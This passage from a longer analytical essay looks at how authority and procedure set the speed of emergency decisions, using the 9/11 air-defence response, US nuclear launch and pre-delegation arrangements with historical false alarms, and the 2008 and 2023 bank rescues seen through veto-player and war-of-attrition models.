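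A conference call might have corrected the mistake. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each started one before 9:30, but none of them included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00. In a Department of Defense transcript, the officer running the Pentagon's call asks the FAA for an update and then asks whether the FAA is there. Operators struggled with incompatible equipment and could not find secure phone numbers. The FAA representative who joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

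### The order to shoot

Before the attacks, officers understood that an order to shoot down an airliner had to come from the president and the secretary of defense. President George W. Bush was in Florida and then on Air Force One, with a phone line to the White House that kept cutting out. The secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had gone to the Pentagon's parking lot to help the rescuers. That left Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in a shelter at the White House.

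| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The Secret Service reports a plane heading for Washington |
| 10:03 | The plane, United 93, crashes, but the shelter does not know |
| 10:10–10:15 | An aide says the plane is 80 miles away, and Cheney authorizes fighters to engage it |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes this to the Pentagon |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order |
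| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send the order to the sector by instant message |

Cheney and Bush both remembered an earlier call in which Bush had approved the idea. The 9/11 Commission found no document that recorded it.

The order took 16 to 21 minutes to get from Cheney to the sector, which did not pass it on to the pilots. Marr told investigators that this was because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his senior officers said they were unsure what the pilots would, or should, do with it. The pilots over Washington therefore still had orders only to identify a plane's type and tail number. At about 10:10 the sector had told them explicitly that they could not shoot.

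The wording may have contributed to the confusion. The White House officer had told the Pentagon that pilots could engage if they could verify that a plane was hijacked. By the time the order reached the sector, it allowed pilots to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond. A plane with a broken radio would meet the second condition. NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, told the 9/11 Commission that his officers were as worried about hitting the wrong airliner as about failing to stop a hijacked one.

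They had reason to worry. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard of another hijacked plane, five to ten miles out, and Cheney again authorized fighters to "take out" the target, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. A pilot would probably have looked before firing, so nobody can say whether he would have shot at it, but the sector's hesitation removed the possibility. Cheney believed that the pilots already had his order, and at 10:39 he told Rumsfeld that they had shot down a couple of planes.

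A shorter chain of calls ran at the same time. A Secret Service agent on two phones relayed what he took to be Cheney's instructions to General David Wherley of the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Wherley told his pilots to fly "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot. The first pilot with those instructions took off at 10:42. Two sets of fighters were then circling the capital under opposite instructions. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about Wherley's fighters, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters did either.

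It is less clear that the law required this chain of calls. According to a declassified memo published by the National Archives, NORAD's peacetime rules allowed its commander to declare a force hostile and order an engagement, and the definition of a hostile force included civilians and terrorists. Arnold testified that he would have used emergency powers to order the shoot-down of United 93 if necessary. But he expected presidential approval to arrive, and the Commission thought it unlikely that NORAD would have acted without it. An emergency power is unlikely to save much time if officers are not sure they have it and nobody has practiced the situation.

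### The order to land

At 9:25 the command center in Herndon banned all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 its staff learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney, who was on his first day as national operations manager, ordered every plane in American airspace to land at the nearest airport.

Sliney did not ask for permission. He told the 9/11 Commission that he was responsible for the safe and efficient operation of the airspace and believed this gave him the authority. Managers at Herndon stopped traffic at particular airports every day, so only the scale of the ban on takeoffs was new to him. The idea of landing every plane came from the advice of supervisors and specialists around him. Belger agreed that Sliney had the authority, and said that officials at the Department of Transportation were reaching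 the same conclusion at the same time.

The 9/11 Commission put the number of planes at about 4,500. Other counts from the time, collected by the aviation news service AIN (2007), range from 4,300 to 4,873, partly because some left out planes flying without instruments. According to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), controllers cleared the sky of commercial and private flights by 12:16, about two and a half hours after the order. The written advisory suspending operations went out only at 11:06, when the landings were well under way.

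Authority explains much of the difference between this order and Cheney's. Sliney had the information, could reach the controllers and thought the decision was his. But his order was also easier to carry out. Controllers were already talking to the pilots, and both knew how to land a plane. They did not have to work out which planes were dangerous, because the order applied to all of them. If Sliney was wrong, passengers would be stranded for a day and airlines would lose revenue, whereas a mistaken shoot-down would have killed everyone on board. There was therefore a real reason to check with a superior first in Cheney's case, but little to gain from it in Sliney's.

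Acting fast was not always better, even for someone with clear authority. Eberhart could have used a Cold War procedure to take control of the airspace from the FAA. As written, the procedure would have switched off navigation aids to keep Soviet bombers from using them, at a time when thousands of airliners were trying to land. He also lacked the radar to keep that many planes apart. He waited for his staff to modify the procedure, and it took effect at around 11:00. Like the routines Allison described, the original procedure fitted the situation badly, but in this case the delay prevented an accident.

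Sliney's quick order did not save any of the four flights either, because hijackers had seized the last of them 14 minutes earlier. A warning to pilots would have had to come before then. Boston asked Herndon at 9:07 to tell planes in the air to secure their cockpits, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. Several FAA officials thought that warning pilots was the airlines' job. A United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19, and his message reached United 93 at 9:24. The captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked two minutes after that.

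### How much time better procedure could have gained

Eberhart testified that NORAD could have shot down the planes if the FAA had reported each hijacking as soon as it knew. He was relying on NORAD's own modeling, and the question he was asked assumed that orders would also have reached the pilots without trouble. The timing of events that morning makes his claim less certain.

If Boston had called the sector at 8:25, as soon as the controller recognized a hijacking, and the fighters had again needed 15 minutes to get airborne, they would have taken off at 8:40. They would then have had less than seven minutes to cover 153 miles and find a plane that was not broadcasting its position. There was also no case yet for shooting the plane down, because the hijacker had just said that they were returning to the airport, and in earlier hijackings that might well have been true.

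An immediate call about United 175 would have given the sector about ten minutes' warning instead of none. The Otis fighters had just taken off, so they might have reached New York in time. But when Bush first heard of the crash at the World Trade Center, he thought a pilot had made a mistake. Before United 175 hit at 9:03, an order to fire would have meant killing everyone on an airliner because of what its hijackers might do. The delay in giving that order was structural, because the evidence that these hijackers meant to crash came from the crashes themselves.

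One piece of evidence came earlier, at 8:24, when a hijacker on American 11 said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller could not make out the words, and Boston did not confirm them from the tape until 9:05. Transcribing the tape faster might have alerted the FAA to a wider plot while three of the planes were still in the air, though it would not have revealed what the hijackers intended.

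American 77 flew east undetected for 36 minutes. A wider search might have given the sector the plane's position, but a quicker phone call would not have. Neither Herndon nor headquarters told all the surrounding centers to look for unidentified planes on their radar. Herndon alerted Dulles airport at 9:21, and controllers there found an unidentified plane 11 minutes later.

Better procedure could have helped most with United 93. If Herndon had accepted Cleveland's offer at 9:36, the military would have had 37 to 47 minutes before the plane could have reached Washington. With the notice it actually received, it would have had 6 to 16 minutes if the passengers had not fought back. The attacks on the two towers had also made the hijackers' intentions clear by 9:36. The FAA knew the plane's position for much of that time, and the Langley fighters were already in the air. Bush and Cheney would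 still have had to decide whether to kill the people on board, but the extra half hour would have let them decide with better information.

### What changed, and how it has worked

Belger dealt with the phones first. The next morning the FAA started setting up direct lines between its control centers and NORAD, along with a conference line that stays open day and night and became the Domestic Events Network. Controllers now had to report even slight deviations at once. The FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties* requires all of the agency's regional control centers to take part in the network, and describes its premise as "a need to share versus a need to know." Classified information is not allowed on the network, so nobody needs a secure phone to join. More than 100 agencies are connected, according to Flying's *Security in the NAS*.

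Bush also shortened the chain of calls needed to shoot down an airliner. In late September 2001 he authorized two Air Force generals, including Arnold, to order the shoot-down of an airliner that threatened a city, according to The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*. This is called pre-delegation, and it lets a subordinate act in defined circumstances without asking again. American presidents had earlier used it for some nuclear weapons. CNN (2001) reported that a general would act only in extraordinary circumstances in which nobody could reach the president. NORAD also increased its alert bases from seven to 26, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD*, and Myers testified that the military now exercised its new procedures with the White House and the FAA.

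Between the attacks and about 2013, fighters intercepted and diverted thousands of aircraft, according to *Noble Eagle Flies On* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of the planes that drew NORAD's attention had pilots who were lost or equipment that was broken, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. A few were real threats, including two hijacked Cuban airliners and the flight on which Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe. CBS News reported in the first years after the attacks that fighters had not fired on any of the planes they intercepted.

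A system with this many false alarms can still work because launching a fighter is reversible. The pilot can look at the plane, dip his wings and return to base. Eberhart said that NORAD could now launch before the FAA asked, by sending fighters up on a training flight and then directing them to the suspect plane. Officers low in the chain can therefore act early on weak evidence, while only a few people can give the order to fire.

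The new arrangements still caused delays in 2004, when Sliney was a manager in New York. An unidentified plane was approaching the city at 300 knots, about six miles a minute. His staff reported it immediately, and a NORAD officer was soon on the phone asking whether he was requesting military intervention. Sliney did not know whether he had the authority, so he asked the others on the conference line. They discussed the value of collaboration before agreeing that he did if time was short. This took several minutes, and by then the plane, which was on a civilian photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

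The new line had removed the notification delay, but nobody had told Sliney what he was allowed to ask for. A memo and a drill could remove this source of delay too.

Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission that if the events of that morning were repeated under the new arrangements, NORAD would have at least 17 minutes to decide what to do about American 11, and fighters would be in position to fire for eight of those minutes. No attack has tested this estimate. He also wanted to see a hostile act, such as a dive toward a city, before anyone fired, because a hijacked plane flying straight and level might still land or its passengers might retake it. He conceded that no air defense could stop someone who took off from a small airport in Kansas and crashed five or ten minutes later.

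## Nuclear launch decisions, which were designed to take minutes

NORAD also watches for nuclear missiles, and the United States has spent decades removing delay from its response to them. A missile launched from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review his options and decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in return.

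In the 1940s American forces could not have acted that fast. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, says the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, once allowed 40 to 45 days to go to war. In 1948 its commander said a single bomber might need five days to take off. By 1957 the command had cut its preparation time to two hours, and solid-fueled missiles later reduced it to minutes.

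Warning times also grew longer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), radars gave about 15 minutes' notice in the early 1960s. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines later raised this to 25 or 30 minutes, except for missiles from nearby submarines.

### From detection to launch

| Stage | Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites register the heat of the engines | Almost at once |
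| Notification | Officers at the command posts confer and alert the president | Within minutes of the launch |
| Interpretation | Officers assess the warning, and radars confirm or contradict it | Radar data about 10 minutes after the launch |
| Authorization | The president chooses an option and proves his identity | Less than 10 minutes |
| Execution | The Pentagon sends the order, and crews fire | 1 minute to send, then 2 minutes for land-based missiles or 15 for submarines |
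| Reversal | None, because nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight | |

These are estimates by analysts and former officials, and no real attack has tested them. The president might have to choose before the radar data arrived. A 1975 RAND estimate, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes from the decision until the American missiles reached high altitude. If a submarine's missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, that would leave eight minutes to detect the attack, assess it and decide.

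Most of the work behind a launch decision is done years earlier. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and planners choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide keeps near the president in a briefcase called the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the plans were too dense for a quick decision, so planners reduced them to a short list, which a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

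The list of options covers only what planners foresaw. If none of them fits, Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, can prepare a new one. General C. Robert Kehler, a former commander, made his staff practice on scenarios that weren't in their guidance. He was thinking of the attacks of 11 September, which he considered a failure of imagination. But in a crisis, Strategic Command would have time to plan only a small new strike, partly because lawyers would still have to review the plan.

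The president's code proves his identity but does not launch the missiles. The Pentagon then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare part of the message with a sealed card from a safe, so they can confirm that the order is genuine without phoning anyone. Five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two can launch them even if the other three refuse.

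Duty officers at several command posts watch the same warnings, and a plane that can take over from the Pentagon's post is always ready to leave within minutes. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three conferences through which a warning could be escalated. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference". If the threat looked possible, they called a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Only the third, a "missile attack conference", brought in the president.

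In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats, or about seven a day, which gave them a great deal of practice. They took four cases to the next level and none to the president. One of the four, in March 1980, concerned a Soviet test missile whose projected path included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended after five minutes.

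This is an escalation chain like the one that failed on 11 September, but the people in it were already on duty and knew whom to call. It also ends with the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Harry Truman's government put this sole authority in writing in 1948, and the Defense Department's 2024 report on nuclear strategy reaffirmed it. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to the president's role as commander in chief, while Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that it also reflects statutes.

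### Permission in advance

In the 1950s the president could not count on reaching his forces in time. In April 1956, Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave air-defense forces advance permission, known as pre-delegation, to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

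In 1959 Eisenhower approved broader instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. He worked on the drafts himself because he worried about giving officers too much latitude.

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the White House. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing those orders. Johnson removed some of the automatic elements and told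 commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

Later governments restricted pre-delegation further. NORAD's commander appears to have kept a narrow power to use low-yield weapons in defense of American and Canadian territory until 1992. Knight-Boyle concludes that pre-delegation then ended. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published in 1998 when the first documents came out, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. The relevant orders are secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

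Kehler attributed the retreat from pre-delegation to its risks outweighing its benefits. The benefits had also shrunk, because once satellites gave earlier warning and orders could reach the forces in seconds, the president could make decisions that Eisenhower had to leave to others. Where people can build a fast and reliable line to the person in charge, they can get much of the benefit of pre-delegation while that person still makes the decision.

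The Soviet Union took the opposite approach in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear bombs had exploded and nobody could reach the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

### Four false warnings

| Date | What the system showed | Who stopped the process | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | American officers, after radars and satellites showed no attack | About 6 minutes |
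| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then changing numbers | Duty officers at the American command posts | Minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer | About 5 minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket that resembled a submarine missile | Russian officers, after tracking its path | Minutes |

In November 1979, simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes this to a technician who put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls that explanation a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing the computers and moved to the live display in a way nobody could reproduce. Before the alarm ended, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him.

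In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false alarm of a missile attack. To keep its lines to the other command posts open, NORAD constantly sent them a test message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers at the different posts compared their screens and found that the numbers did not match, followed no logical pattern and did not appear in the data coming directly from the sensors.

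The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically started other preparations, a routine of the kind Allison described. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message so a broken line could no longer look like an attack.

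Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was the official who came closest to calling the president. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, then phoned again to say there were 2,200, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was one minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other systems showed no launches.

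The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980. June 1980 seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty chip was putting 2s among the zeros.

Petrov had a harder problem in 1983. In the two American cases, the sensors had detected nothing and the error arose later in the warning system, so officers could quickly check one source against another. Petrov's satellite system was itself reporting launches, and Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon several minutes later. By his later account, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He reported a false alarm without being certain that it was one. The error was probably caused by sunlight reflected from clouds.

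Tension between Washington and Moscow made 1983 a bad year to have to guess whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review, which concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives calmer relations as one reason American officers doubted the warning they received in November 1979.

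The rocket detected in January 1995 was real, but it carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system in response. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

In 2026 the United States proposed that the five established nuclear powers (itself, Russia, China, Britain and France) notify one another of missile launches. The proposal had not gained consensus by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such notices can remove one source of false alarms if each government passes them on to the people watching its early-warning screens.

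Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, saying that trained people had evaluated the data at every step and caught the error. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have launched the bombers if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. Both views can be right, since officers dismissed the alarms partly because the sensors showed no launches, and during a Soviet test the sensors would have detected a real one. Hart and Goldwater also worried that a real attack might arrive while officers were still trying to explain stray data.

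### Whether a second person should have to agree

Two senior officials have tried informally to add a second approval. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man could legally stop a launch order, and officers had no obligation to follow their instructions.

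Several proposals would put a check into law. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced that May would require the secretary of defense to certify that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require certification from the attorney general but suspend the requirement during an enemy attack.

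Opponents reply that requiring any second approval would weaken deterrence. An adversary might hope to strike while American officials were still arguing, or to kill the official whose consent the president needed. Officials would also dispute whether an attack was under way and the exemption therefore applied. Knight-Boyle adds that an unelected official would gain a veto over an elected president, which might be unconstitutional, and that a secretary of defense would be a weak check because the president appoints the secretary.

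The argument for speed is strong when missiles are in the air, but these bills would not restrict retaliation. If the president wants to strike first and no attack is imminent, there is no need to decide within minutes. Kehler expected that officers would then slow the decision themselves by asking why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a conventional war in which the president believes the other side is about to use nuclear weapons. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, was not very worried about a president ordering a launch out of nowhere, but he thought there was little protection against one who became erratic during a war.

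William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina want instead to give the president more time by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option of launching them on a warning alone. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being turned off, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. But he accepts that a president has less reason to hurry when more submarines are at sea and more bombers are ready, since those weapons could survive an attack. A government can therefore reduce time pressure by making it safer to wait, although an adversary might mistake the preparations for the start of an attack.

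### What made this speed possible

The decision can be made in minutes because planners knew what event to prepare for. A missile attack has a recognizable beginning, and physics determines the missile's flight time. The satellites and radars dedicated to detecting a launch do so in different ways, so an error in one may not appear in the other. The president has undisputed authority to choose from a prepared list of responses.

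All this has been expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces cites an estimate of $946 billion to operate and modernize American nuclear forces over ten years, though much of that pays for the weapons themselves. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control describes a network of perhaps 250 systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing.

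In an unfamiliar emergency, governments would not know the threat in advance and probably would not have sensors to detect it. American satellites recognized a launch by comparing its heat with that of earlier Soviet missiles, but a new kind of event has no earlier examples. Officials could still prepare some of the responses. They can decide who may order a shutdown, and have lawyers review that power, without knowing what will make it necessary. They could also set up staffed command posts, open communication lines and a way to check that an order is genuine, all for far less than a nuclear arsenal costs.

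Brzezinski could wait for Odom's third call because he knew roughly when the missiles would land and how many minutes the president needed before then. In an emergency of an unknown kind, officials would find it much harder to know how long they had, and might not be able to tell whether waiting another hour for better evidence was safe.

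## The bank rescues of 2008 and 2023, with and without a vote in Congress

Rescuing an American bank takes the consent of several people, whereas the president can order a nuclear launch alone. In September 2008 the government wanted a new law to deal with a financial crisis, and the House of Representatives voted it down before passing a revised version four days later. In March 2023 officials guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank two days after it closed. Two boards and the Treasury Secretary had to approve the guarantee, but Congress didn't have to vote because it had created the necessary power in 1991.

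### When a shock makes agreement possible

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared governments by counting their veto players. For American legislation, these are the House, the Senate and the president. In a coalition government, each member party is a veto player. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when the members of each are more united.

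Suppose a policy can take any value on a line, and each player prefers values closer to its own ideal point. A player will accept a proposal only if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses the term "winset" of the status quo for the set of proposals that every player would accept. The table shows the winset for three players, with ideal points at 2, 5 and 8.

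| Player | Accepts if the status quo is 6 | If it is 9 | If it is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2 | −2 to 6 | −5 to 9 | −8 to 12 |
| At 5 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 9 | −2 to 12 |
| At 8 | 6 to 10 | 7 to 9 | 4 to 12 |
| All three | Nothing | 7 to 9 | 4 to 12 |

With the status quo at 6, any move to the left hurts the player at 8 and any move to the right hurts the other two, so nothing can change. If a shock pushes the status quo to 12, every point between 4 and 12 becomes an improvement for all three players, even though their preferences haven't changed.

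The player at 5 makes no difference in any column, because whatever satisfies the players at 2 and 8 also satisfies the one between them. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". The number of approvals is therefore a poor guide to how hard a decision will be, since ten officials who want roughly the same thing can be easier to satisfy than two who want different things.

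The theory predicts that a severe crisis makes agreement possible, but not what the players will agree on. The outcome depends partly on who makes the proposal. With the status quo at 12, the player at 8 could propose 8 and get it, while the player at 2 could hold out for a value just above 4. The theory also doesn't predict when they will agree. It assumes that players compare an offer with the status quo, but a player who expects a better offer next week may reject one it prefers to the status quo.

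### Why agreement still takes time

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains this kind of waiting with the war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. In the paper's version, two groups agree that the government must close a budget deficit but disagree about who should pay. The group that gives in first pays the larger share. Both groups suffer while the deficit continues, and neither knows how much the other is suffering.

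A group gives in when the cost of waiting a little longer equals the chance that the other side is about to give in, multiplied by what it would gain if that happened. Say that a rescue costs 100, and the loser will pay 70 and the winner 30. Winning is then worth 40. If each day of delay costs a group 2, it should keep waiting as long as it sees more than a 5 percent chance that the other side will give in that day. If a market crash raises the daily cost to 10, it should wait only if it sees more than a 25 percent chance. (The full model also lets the debt grow during the delay.)

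In this model, the groups that suffer most give in early, so with each day that passes without a concession, a group learns that its opponent is tougher than it might have hoped. Eventually one group decides it is the weaker side and gives in. This can happen without any visible event, which could explain why governments sometimes accept a plan they had already rejected. Raymond Poincaré's successful French program of 1926 closely resembled his program of 1924, and Israel's government had turned down many parts of its 1985 stabilization before adopting them.

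Nobody waits if the groups will split the cost equally, because there is nothing to win by holding out. The groups also don't wait if everyone knows which one is weaker, since that group may as well give in at once. The more unequal the split, the longer the expected delay.

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested some of these predictions on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilize in a crisis, just after an election, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The result for crises is hard to interpret, because a country without a crisis has nothing to stabilize. The study concerns deficits and inflation, which governments can put off dealing with for years, so applying the model to a crisis that lasts days is an extrapolation, though the incentive to wait for someone else to pay doesn't depend on the length of the delay.

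### The vote in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, after a long fall in the value of American mortgages. Banks stopped trusting one another enough to lend. The table starts from Lehman's failure, which is generous because there had been earlier signs, including the near-collapse of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March.

| Date | Event | Day |
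|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Lehman files for bankruptcy | 0 |
| 16 September | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion | 1 |
| 20 September | The Treasury asks Congress for $700 billion | 5 |
| 29 September | The House rejects the bill, 228 to 205 | 14 |
| 1 October | The Senate passes an expanded bill, 74 to 25 | 16 |
| 3 October | The House passes it, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it | 18 |
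| 14 October | The Treasury announces that it will buy shares in banks | 29 |
| 28 October | The first money reaches the banks | 43 |

The Treasury's three-page request would have let the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, buy mortgage-related assets from banks, and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. His staff had sketched a similar rescue in April, under the title "Break the Glass", but did not send it to Congress because they expected Congress to refuse unless the danger was already obvious. In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo was still around 6. Preparing early saved some drafting time, but Congress would not consent until Lehman failed.

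By 28 September the leaders of both parties had agreed on a bill, but the House defeated it the next day. Democrats voted 140 to 95 for it, and Republicans voted 133 to 65 against it. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell almost 9 percent that day.

The leaders who negotiated the bill could not get enough of their members to vote for it, which exposes a weakness in treating the House as a single player. Tsebelis does this by replacing a chamber that decides by majority with one imaginary member near its center. The shortcut is often reasonable, but he notes that American legislative majorities are less stable than those in a country like France.

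The war of attrition explains some of what happened. The rescue was unpopular, the election was five weeks away, and each party wanted the other to supply the votes. Alesina and his colleagues point out that both sides have a reason to hold out just before an election, because the result may show which is stronger. The fall in share prices then made waiting more harmful, including for voters with retirement savings. But some members thought the government should not rescue banks at all, so they weren't waiting for a better moment to give in. Many of them voted no again on 3 October.

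The effect of the market is also hard to separate from the effect of changes in the bill. The Senate added tax breaks and a temporary increase in the limit on insured bank deposits, from $100,000 to $250,000. Members who changed their votes could cite the market, or they could say that the additions made it a different bill.

The rejection of the first bill is the best-known event of those weeks, but it accounts for only four of the 43 days. Negotiating that bill took nine days, and after the law passed, the Treasury needed another 25 to decide how to use the money and pay it out. The four-day delay may still have done disproportionate damage, since investors learned from the vote that the government might not act.

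Congress used the nine days of negotiation to add safeguards. It released the money in instalments, created an inspector to oversee it, limited executives' pay and dropped the ban on court review. The final law also let the Treasury buy financial instruments other than mortgage assets. The Treasury used this power to buy shares in banks, which was much faster than pricing millions of doubtful mortgages. The Treasury had also wanted some of this flexibility, so Congress deserves only part of the credit for it. The rescue itself changed much less in the four days after the rejection.

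### The weekend in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served startups and technology workers. Well over 90% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a large loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion by the end of Thursday, according to My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*.

| Date | Event | Day |
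|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank announces its loss, and a run begins | 0 |
| Friday 10 March | California's regulator closes the bank | 2 |
| Sunday 12 March | The Treasury Secretary approves a guarantee of all deposits | 4 |
| Monday 13 March | Depositors can withdraw all their money | 5 |

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over. The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, so deposits above the insurance limit are usually at risk. Congress wrote this rule in 1991, partly to stop regulators from routinely protecting large depositors, but added a "systemic risk exception" for failures that could harm the wider economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) lists five legal requirements for using the exception.

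At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the president. The FDIC had five board members at the time and the Federal Reserve had six, so at least nine people had to agree, four from each board and the secretary, Janet Yellen.

They took all these steps on the Sunday. The FDIC's board voted unanimously to recommend the guarantee, and the FDIC sent Yellen the recommendation the same day (FDIC 2023). That evening the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that she had approved it and that depositors would have their money on Monday morning. The announcement also covered Signature Bank in New York, which state regulators had closed that day.

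Several approvals could fit into one day because the law already specified who had to give them. Nobody had to work out whether Yellen was the right official or whether a committee of Congress expected a say. Neither board had to wait for the other before starting, so requiring the second board's approval added no time if both finished together.

The officials also only had to decide whether following the least-cost rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and whether the exception would reduce the harm. They could answer yes or no without designing a rescue. In 2008 Congress had to decide how much to spend, what to buy, who would supervise the spending and what to demand from the banks in return.

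The agencies' staff already knew the subject. The FDIC regularly closes failed banks, often on a Friday so that it can work through the weekend while branches are shut. Its lawyers knew the exception, and its staff could prepare a memorandum while others looked for a buyer. Everyone also knew that delay would do much more harm once banks and markets opened on Monday, so they had little reason to hold out past Sunday night.

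The law also required the FDIC to recover any loss the guarantee caused the insurance fund through a special charge on banks, according to Mondaq's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors*. In Alesina and Drazen's model, groups delay because each hopes to shift the cost to the other. Congress had already assigned the cost to banks 32 years earlier, and the banks had no vote that weekend.

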